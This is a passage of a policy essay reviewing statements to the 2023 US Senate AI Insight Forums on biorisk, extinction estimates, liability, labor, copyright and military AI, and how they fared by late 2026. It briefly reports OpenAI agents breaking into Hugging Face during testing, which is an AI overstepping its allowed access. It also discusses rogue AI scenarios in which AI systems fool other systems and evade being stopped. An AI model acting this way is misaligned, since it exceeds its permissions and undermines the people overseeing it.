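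Casagrande was more worried about the trend. In a second test, his team repeated more than a dozen questions 10,000 times on versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. Those versions did significantly worse. He concluded that the errors would become rarer and that models able to give real help might be available within a year.

Casagrande acknowledged that a model's correct answers do not show that it adds anything to a search engine or a library. He described a study by the research organization RAND in which teams wrote plans for an attack. Teams with a language model did significantly better on the operational side than those with only the internet, but no better on the science. Because the study had few teams and many participants were new to language models, he called for much larger controlled experiments.

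Ng doubted that a lack of advice was the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. ChatGPT can tell anyone how to win an Olympic medal, he wrote, but winning one remains very hard, and most of the biologists he had asked thought the same was true of biological weapons. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would use AI to produce many cheap cures before terrorists could use it to produce a weapon. But new drugs must pass years of safety and efficacy trials, so the cures could easily arrive after the danger.

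*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the kind of trial Casagrande wanted, with 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports Ng's view for beginners using mid-2025 models. The trial did not test newer models or trained scientists, whom Casagrande also worried about.

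Anthropic has had the same difficulty. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are released before the results are ready. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treats that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, which is for AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. The higher threshold is for AI that can replace the few experts able to develop new kinds. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

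### Regulating applications instead of models

Schumer (2023) opened the forum by asking for new comparisons, saying in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* that he had heard enough about fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. Ng's statement begins by comparing AI to electricity.

Ng wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars, because people can say what a good or bad result is for each. He thought it a mistake to regulate the underlying models, and especially to judge their risk by the computing power used to train them, as Biden's executive order did. He compared models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can drive machinery in a weapons laboratory, and governments regulate the weapons rather than the motors. He wanted stricter rules for products that reach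 more people, since a chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more false information than one with 100.

Size is a crude measure of danger, as the comparison suggests. But unlike a larger motor, which does the same thing with more force, a larger model can often do things that a smaller one cannot do at all. Ng also described a model that is in a company's data center and not yet a product as "essentially a piece of math". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face at that stage, during testing, when there was no application to regulate.

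He did support some new rules. He asked Congress to make large platforms share data with agencies, researchers and journalists, and to fund government scientists to estimate how likely particular disasters are.

*Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), which is headed "The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era", put "doomerism" first among those risks. Casado was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He complained that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data, and he feared that their predictions would lead to rules that only large companies could afford. He also argued that bans on open models would shut out university researchers and that slower progress would help China.

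Casado also argued that open models are safer because many people can inspect them and fix their flaws. This is a good argument for ordinary open-source software, which programmers can read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and having them does not tell anyone why the model acts as it does. He was wrong to write that the industry had "now solved this problem". Kaplan, writing for the same forum, called working out what happens inside a model "a very difficult problem", and three years later Amodei still lists how well developers can see inside a model among the factors that will decide whether they lose control of it.

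Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Casado's firm, attended the second forum, on innovation. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published that June, he had argued that AI is not alive and has no motives, so it is a category error to think it will decide to kill people. Russell's chess program is a fair answer, since it also has no motives in Andreessen's sense but still beats people who try to stop it from winning. Andreessen also compared supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition, saying that some were sincere and others hoped to profit from the law.

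Ng argued that tools for finding software flaws favor defenders against cyberattacks, because defenders can repair the flaws they find. He made an exception for attackers with better AI than their victims, such as a foreign state attacking a regional bank. That exception matters more now, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders without such a model are at the same disadvantage as the bank against attackers who have one.

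### Ng's estimate of the risk of extinction

Ng wrote that he could see no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction, and that most arguments for it amount to "it could happen". He compared disproving the possibility to proving that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy humanity. He also put numbers on one scenario. The last column below replaces his numbers with less optimistic ones for illustration.

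| Step, over the next 100 years | Ng's estimate | Illustrative alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | under 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | under 1 in 100 | 50% |
| The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone | under 1 in 100 | 20% |
| All three | under 1 in 10 million | 1% |

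Ng's calculation is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000. He wrote that at that rate, this scenario would be expected to cause extinction about once in a billion years. Replacing the three factors with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 gives 0.01, or 1 percent a century, which is 100,000 times as high. Each change looks modest to someone who already worries about AI. Nobody has the data to show which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

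Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. The second should be the chance that other systems fail to stop a rogue AI, given that a leading developer has already failed to prevent one. Those two failures are probably correlated, because companies use similar training methods and safeguards. A system that can fool other systems is also more likely to be good at acquiring weapons. If Ng estimated each step on its own, his result is too low.

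His first number also has to cover every leading system built in a century. If it instead applies to each system, and companies build 1,000 of them with independent risks, the chance that at least one goes rogue is about 63 percent.

Ng defended that first number by arguing that AI systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. But Russell and Bourgon worried about what a system would pursue, and a system can know what people want and still pursue something else.

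The estimate also covers only one route to extinction. Several systems might act together, a person might give an AI a murderous goal, or, as Bengio feared, organizations might slowly hand over control. The total risk is at least as high as the risk of any one route. The billion-year figure is also based on the danger staying the same in every century, but the danger would depend heavily on how capable AI is and how well people control it.

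Ng acknowledged some of this. He called the calculation a hypothetical illustration of a method, not a definitive answer, and said that some assumptions were debatable, such as the rogue AI being one of the leading systems. He wrote that government scientists should carry out a more rigorous study. He still believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

He suggested that others gave higher estimates because people overestimate the likelihood of disasters they can easily picture, a finding he took from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. That might explain why someone's estimate is too high, but only if there is some other reason to think it is.

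### Black holes and a search for AGI

In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared fears of AI catastrophe to an earlier fear about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people had worried that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but nothing of the kind happened when it started up in 2008. Omaar thought it would have been wrong to halt physics research over that possibility, and she objected to the phrase "God-like AI" as a way of making scientists sound reckless.

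Physicists had a strong reply to the fear that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. AI developers cannot give the same answer, because there is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence.

Because senators could not tell which experts were right, Omaar did not think they should ignore the risk. She was doubtful about an international panel like the one on climate change, since AI safety research was so young that any consensus might be brittle. She proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, design tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan what to do next. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it.

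An institute that raises the alarm once AGI exists would suit a Congress that couldn't agree on how likely AGI was, but its warning would come too late for those who most feared AGI, such as Bourgon.

### The argument over motives

When Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom), some people answered zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with "a financial interest in the matter", including AI company employees and investors. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them. Omaar gave no number but put the risk in the same range as other unproven risks, such as the black hole.

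Nobody has published the list of answers, so Russell's observation is hard to check. Financial interest cannot be the whole explanation, because Kaplan and Mądry worked for companies with a great deal at stake and both wrote that the risk was serious. Russell also argued that people are entitled to be skeptical only if they know how to keep such AI under control, and nobody in the room claimed to know. That standard is too strict, because someone may reasonably doubt that AGI is coming soon, as some guests did, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

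Ng wrote that large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep out competitors, that nonprofits do it to raise money, and that individuals do it for speaking fees, though he accepted that some of the fear was sincere. Guests told Miller that someone at the forum suggested that companies wanted regulation to block competitors, and that other attendees quickly dismissed the idea. It deserved more discussion, because a licensing system could well protect the companies that can afford to comply, whatever its proponents' motives. But a company can gain from a rule that is also needed, so Ng's accusation does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

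The guests also disagreed about whether AGI was the right disaster to discuss, and Janet Haven urged more attention to harms already happening in her statement. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) nevertheless listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. The last was that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk and that the federal government should help it happen quickly, which would have been hard to accept for anyone who had just put that risk at zero.

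## Statements on discrimination, work, liability, copyright and military use

*Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023) answered the eighth forum's question about doomsday by asking Congress to deal first with the harm AI was already doing, such as racially biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits. Haven accepted that AI might one day cause a catastrophe, but she argued that nobody can prove or disprove a prediction about superintelligence, whereas the politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do.

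She believed that laws against present harms would also help with later ones. Such laws would require developers to test their systems and report the results, and would keep systems that proved unsafe, ineffective or discriminatory out of use. She wrote that people who fear extinction also need this option to refuse AI. She found the usual meaning of alignment too narrow, because a system can do exactly what its developer intends and still serve a bad purpose.

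A testing law would give regulators staff and authority that they could later use against larger dangers, but many of the tests would not apply to those dangers. For example, checking a benefits system for racial bias does not show whether a chatbot can help with a cyberattack. Haven also counted a machine that finds and attacks weak points in critical infrastructure among her "thought experiments". Part of that scenario became real within about three years, with OpenAI's Astra.

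Senator Chuck Schumer's office lists Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, among those who sent statements to the same forum. Miller's account of the session, based largely on interviews, does not include her answer to the question.

### Discrimination, elections and tools that do not work

Damon Hewitt runs the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which brings racial justice cases. *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (Hewitt, 2023), submitted to the forum on elections, describes one of these cases. Before the 2020 election, two right-wing activists, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, sent 85,000 robocalls, mostly to Black Americans. The recording falsely claimed that police and debt collectors would use the personal details of people who voted by mail. The activists hired a voice actor for a few hundred dollars and spent $1,000 on the calls, or just over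 one cent per call.

They had chosen their targets by zip code. Hewitt expected imitators to buy lists of Black voters for as little as 8 cents a person, clone the voice of someone those voters trusted, and produce the message in many languages almost instantly. He asked Congress to ban discrimination by algorithms, require bias testing before and after deployment, and make developers liable for unsafe or ineffective products. He also wanted rules on transparency and on consent for the use of personal data in training.

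In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Johnson (2023), president of the civil rights organization NAACP, called for regular audits of AI systems with outside verification. He used the FBI's fingerprint database as an example. It includes people who were arrested but never convicted, and because police arrest Black men disproportionately, background checks that use the database hurt them most. This injustice would exist without AI, though, and the FBI could reduce it by correcting its records.

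Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked senators to check before writing a new rule whether the harm comes from the technology or from someone misusing it, and whether a law already covers it. Huddleston (2023), in *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston*, also opposed mandatory warning labels on election material made with AI. She argued that a broad definition could require a label for a photo filter, and that voters who saw labels everywhere would stop noticing them. She added that the First Amendment protects political advertising, so a rule that forces campaigns to say something needs particular care.

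Hewitt's own case gives her some support. The court ruled against Burkman and Wohl under the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871. But the ruling came in March 2023, more than two years after the election. The court had stopped the calls earlier with a restraining order, but such an order would be little help against Hewitt's other example, a fake message on election day saying that a polling place has lost power and voting is postponed.

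In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission soon ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI voices, and it fined the consultant responsible, Steve Kramer, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Existing law was flexible enough to cover voice cloning, but the commission applied it only after voters had received the calls.

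Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote about software that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, commit another crime or do well in a job. In *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, Narayanan (2023) argued that these tools are inherently error-prone because the outcome depends on things nobody can know when the prediction is made.

Narayanan's main example was a tool from Epic, a medical software company, that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Epic had claimed an accuracy of 76 to 83 percent, but an independent evaluation found 63 percent. Accuracy here means the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would get 50 percent. An Epic executive was a guest at the same forum as Narayanan.

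Bias audits can miss this kind of failure. Narayanan noted that audits of two leading hiring tools had not tested whether the tools worked, and a program that chose applicants at random could pass a test for bias. He therefore wanted minimum performance standards for the most consequential decisions, checks by outside auditors, and a right for people to have decisions explained and to contest them. Like Ng, he wanted rules that fit each use of AI, and he saw no need for a new agency.

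Performance standards would not be enough without Johnson's bias audits, as another of Narayanan's examples shows. The health company Optum sold a tool that predicted patients' future costs, and hospitals used it to decide who needed extra help. Optum could say that its cost predictions were accurate, but because hospitals had spent less on Black patients in the past, the tool gave those patients lower priority than equally sick White patients.

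As of late 2026, Congress has not passed a general ban on algorithmic discrimination or a law on AI in campaign advertising. Hewitt's organization wrote a model bill in December 2023, and twenty other groups endorsed it, according to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Senate AI Report Does Not Sufficiently Protect Civil Rights*. Existing civil rights laws still apply, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking practices that hurt one group more than another. Many complaints about biased algorithms are of this kind, so enforcement of the existing laws Huddleston relies on now depends heavily on private lawsuits and the states.

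### Bargaining, surveillance and jobs

In their written statements to the workforce forum, unions complained mostly about how employers' use of AI affects people who still have jobs. Bonnie Castillo, executive director of National Nurses United, wrote that hospitals were using it to give nurses more patients and to have cheaper staff follow instructions instead of relying on nurses' judgment. Her *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum: Workforce* (2023) describes a Michigan hospital where an automated handover system left out basic facts about patients, so nurses were unknowingly exposed to Covid and patients with weak immune systems ended up in Covid or flu units. She also cited an evaluation which found that a sepsis tool had missed over 67 percent of cases.

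Castillo wanted hospitals and developers to prove that a system is safe and effective for a particular group of patients before using it on them. She also wanted nurses to have a legal right to override AI and to bargain over whether a hospital introduces it. Hospitals that take part in Medicare and Medicaid would have to accept this bargaining. She wrote that skilled nursing "by its very definition, cannot be automated" and that no AI can be tuned finely enough to an individual patient. If she is right, many systems could never meet her burden of proof, which would effectively ban them.

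Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, spoke for the union, which has many members in call centers. Its secretary-treasurer, Ameenah Salaam, wrote its *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (Salaam, 2023), which report a survey of nearly 3,000 of those members, carried out with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most said automatic call monitoring and coaching software made their work more stressful. Tools that helped them find product information or learn the job were associated with higher job satisfaction. The survey covers only one union's members, but the finding about helpful tools makes it more believable, since a union campaigning against AI had no obvious reason to publish that result.

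The union asked for a ban on abusive surveillance, a right to appeal an AI system's decision to a human, and a legal duty on employers to bargain over AI. Salaam gave the example of the National Eating Disorders Association, which replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot four days after their union election became official. It had to shut the chatbot down when users published its inappropriate answers.

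Amanda Ballantyne represented the AFL-CIO at two other forums. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later set of principles, calls for worker input from research and development through to collective bargaining.

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), wanted AI to spread faster. Atkinson (2023) told the senators that fears of mass unemployment rest on the "lump of labor fallacy", the idea that the economy has a fixed amount of work. He argued that when a machine makes production cheaper, prices fall or wages and profits rise, and people spend the extra money, which creates other jobs. He wrote that American workers had become about seven times as productive since 1900, yet unemployment was no higher. If an insurance company used AI to cut its staff by a tenth, he argued, the workers who lost their jobs might suffer, but millions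 of customers would pay slightly less.

He did want more help for people who lose their jobs, including better unemployment insurance, which Congress would fund by raising a tax on employers. The day after the forum he published ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023), in which he agreed with the unions that consulting workers makes AI more effective. He rejected the idea that AI should complement workers and never eliminate jobs, arguing that the country would still have elevator operators if it had followed that principle.

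Atkinson's history is good evidence about total employment, but it does not address a nurse's objection to an algorithm setting her workload. He cited an OECD finding that most workers said their jobs improved after AI was introduced. That finding is compatible with the call-center survey, because the effect depends on whether the tool helps workers or monitors them.

His forecast of gradual change has held up less well for office workers. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) on research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers point to AI as a possible cause and attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, so total employment kept growing, as Atkinson expected.

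In his *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), Schumer told the workforce forum that government must help prevent job displacement, a position Atkinson had just argued against. Congress has not made AI a mandatory subject of bargaining or created a general right to human review. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead 40 organizations that asked in 2026 for worker protections in any federal AI law. Stricter state laws may be challenged in court, because Trump has ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI rules. National Nurses United's *NNU on Trump executive order seeking to ban state A.I. regulation* condemns the order as a danger to patients.

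### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's maker

Section 230 protects an online service from liability only for information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. The dispute at the sixth forum was therefore about who creates a chatbot's answer.

Mackenzie Arnold's written statement, which Miller quotes, argues that generative AI produces new material "rather than merely hosting existing information". Arnold expected uncertainty over whether Section 230 protects AI companies to last until Congress acted, and pointed to a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would deny them that protection. Tegmark had asked for the same clarification.

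Daniel Castro of ITIF wanted Congress to amend Section 230 to protect generative AI. He compared a chatbot to a search engine, since both take a user's request and build a result from information from elsewhere. According to the summary of his statement on privacy and liability, he argued that making an AI service liable when nearly identical services are not would discourage innovation.

The comparison to a search engine works for some chatbot answers. If a chatbot accurately summarizes a newspaper article that turns out to be false, the falsehood came from the newspaper. But if it invents a criminal record for a real person, no one else provided that information, and a search engine doesn't invent anything by showing a link. Courts have often asked whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and under that test the invented record is hard to protect from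 liability.

Even without the protection, a company would be liable for a mistake only if the person suing proved their case. After ChatGPT generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money, he sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The ruling weakens Castro's warning about innovation, although a company that wins still has to pay its lawyers.

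The forum also discussed which company should pay for harm when one supplies the data, another trains the model and a third builds the product. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that most participants favored holding liable whichever company was best placed to prevent the harm. That principle is sensible, but a court would still have to decide which company that was.

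Congress has adopted neither proposal. Hawley tried to pass his bill without a vote in December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. In an early lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230, so the case did not settle the question.

### Actors' likenesses and scraped news

Representatives of Hollywood's actors and studios attended the seventh forum weeks after a long strike. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, wanted a federal property right in a person's voice and likeness. He endorsed the NO FAKES Act, then a draft bill against digital replicas of people without their consent. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, was not ready to support it. This account of their dispute comes from Miller's reporting and interviews.

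The union's new contract already gave its members substantial control over their digital replicas, but it binds only the companies that signed it. The union also needed a law to cover everyone else, such as a stranger who puts an actor's face in a fake advertisement.

Sheffner accepted that Congress could protect performers from being replaced without their permission. He wanted a narrow bill with stronger protection for free speech, presumably because films often portray real people who have not consented. The association also opposed any rule forcing studios to put "made with AI" labels in movie scenes, which it said could amount to compelled speech.

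This disagreement turned out to be about drafting. The sponsors formally introduced a revised bill in July 2024, and both the union and the studios supported it. They reintroduced it in April 2025, but it has not become law. Tennessee and California have passed their own protections.

Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild, told Miller that OpenAI and other companies had copied nearly every article on news websites to train their models, violating the sites' terms of service. Nobody outside the companies knew how much they had copied, because they did not disclose their training data. He asked senators to support tax credits for hiring local journalists, which would help newsrooms but would not make AI companies pay for the articles they had copied.

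Publishers shared his anger about the copying, but they were also using the technology. NewsGuild belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and Salaam complained in her comments that the newspaper company Gannett had published AI-written stories under the names of invented authors.

Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, thought existing law could handle many of these questions. In *AI* (2023), the foundation's statement to the forum, he noted that streaming, digitized books and search engines also alarmed copyright owners before courts and companies found a balance. He asked Congress to put progress in science and the arts ahead of the interests of any one group of owners. The history is encouraging, but unlike a search engine, which sends readers to the newspaper, a chatbot can give them the news without a visit.

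Congress has left the copyright question to the courts. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft a month after the forum. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, which requires no permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Another judge had already rejected a fair use defense from a company that trained a legal research tool on a competitor's material, so American courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is fair use.

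### Military and intelligence exemptions

At the final forum, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that the rules on government AI left out the agencies whose mistakes could do the most damage. The Brennan Center's statement listed exemptions in federal law and Biden's executive order for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, including from publishing what they use AI for. The ACLU called this a "two-tiered approach", and its representative, Patrick Toomey, asked Congress for enforceable safeguards before flawed systems became entrenched.

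Teresa Carlson represented General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that had led a €209 million investment in Helsing, which was putting AI into Europe's Eurofighter jet. In *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*, Carlson (2023) called for the United States and its allies to adopt uniform rules that favor innovation, so that together they could compete with China. She also asked for public money to lower the cost of computing power.

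Carlson agreed that the military should deploy AI only when it is ready and with enough human supervision, because too many mistakes would slow the adoption of AI throughout society, which she called her firm's "ultimate goal". That gives companies a motive to avoid failures the public hears about. The motive is weaker for the secret systems that worried the ACLU, because their failures may never become public.

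Secrecy is a good reason not to publish a list of classified systems, but it is not a reason for an agency to skip testing them. Inspectors with security clearances could check the results, and suppliers that already wait until their products are ready would have little to fear from testing.

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, told Miller that nobody at the forum wanted to adopt AI "willy nilly". Matthew Biggs, president of a union that represents federal engineers, used the same phrase about companies wanting the government to bet billions of dollars on AI. He asked for strict oversight of that money and a human role in every national security decision.

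The exemptions are still there in late 2026. The rules that the Trump administration issued for federal agencies in April 2025 also leave out national security systems. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*
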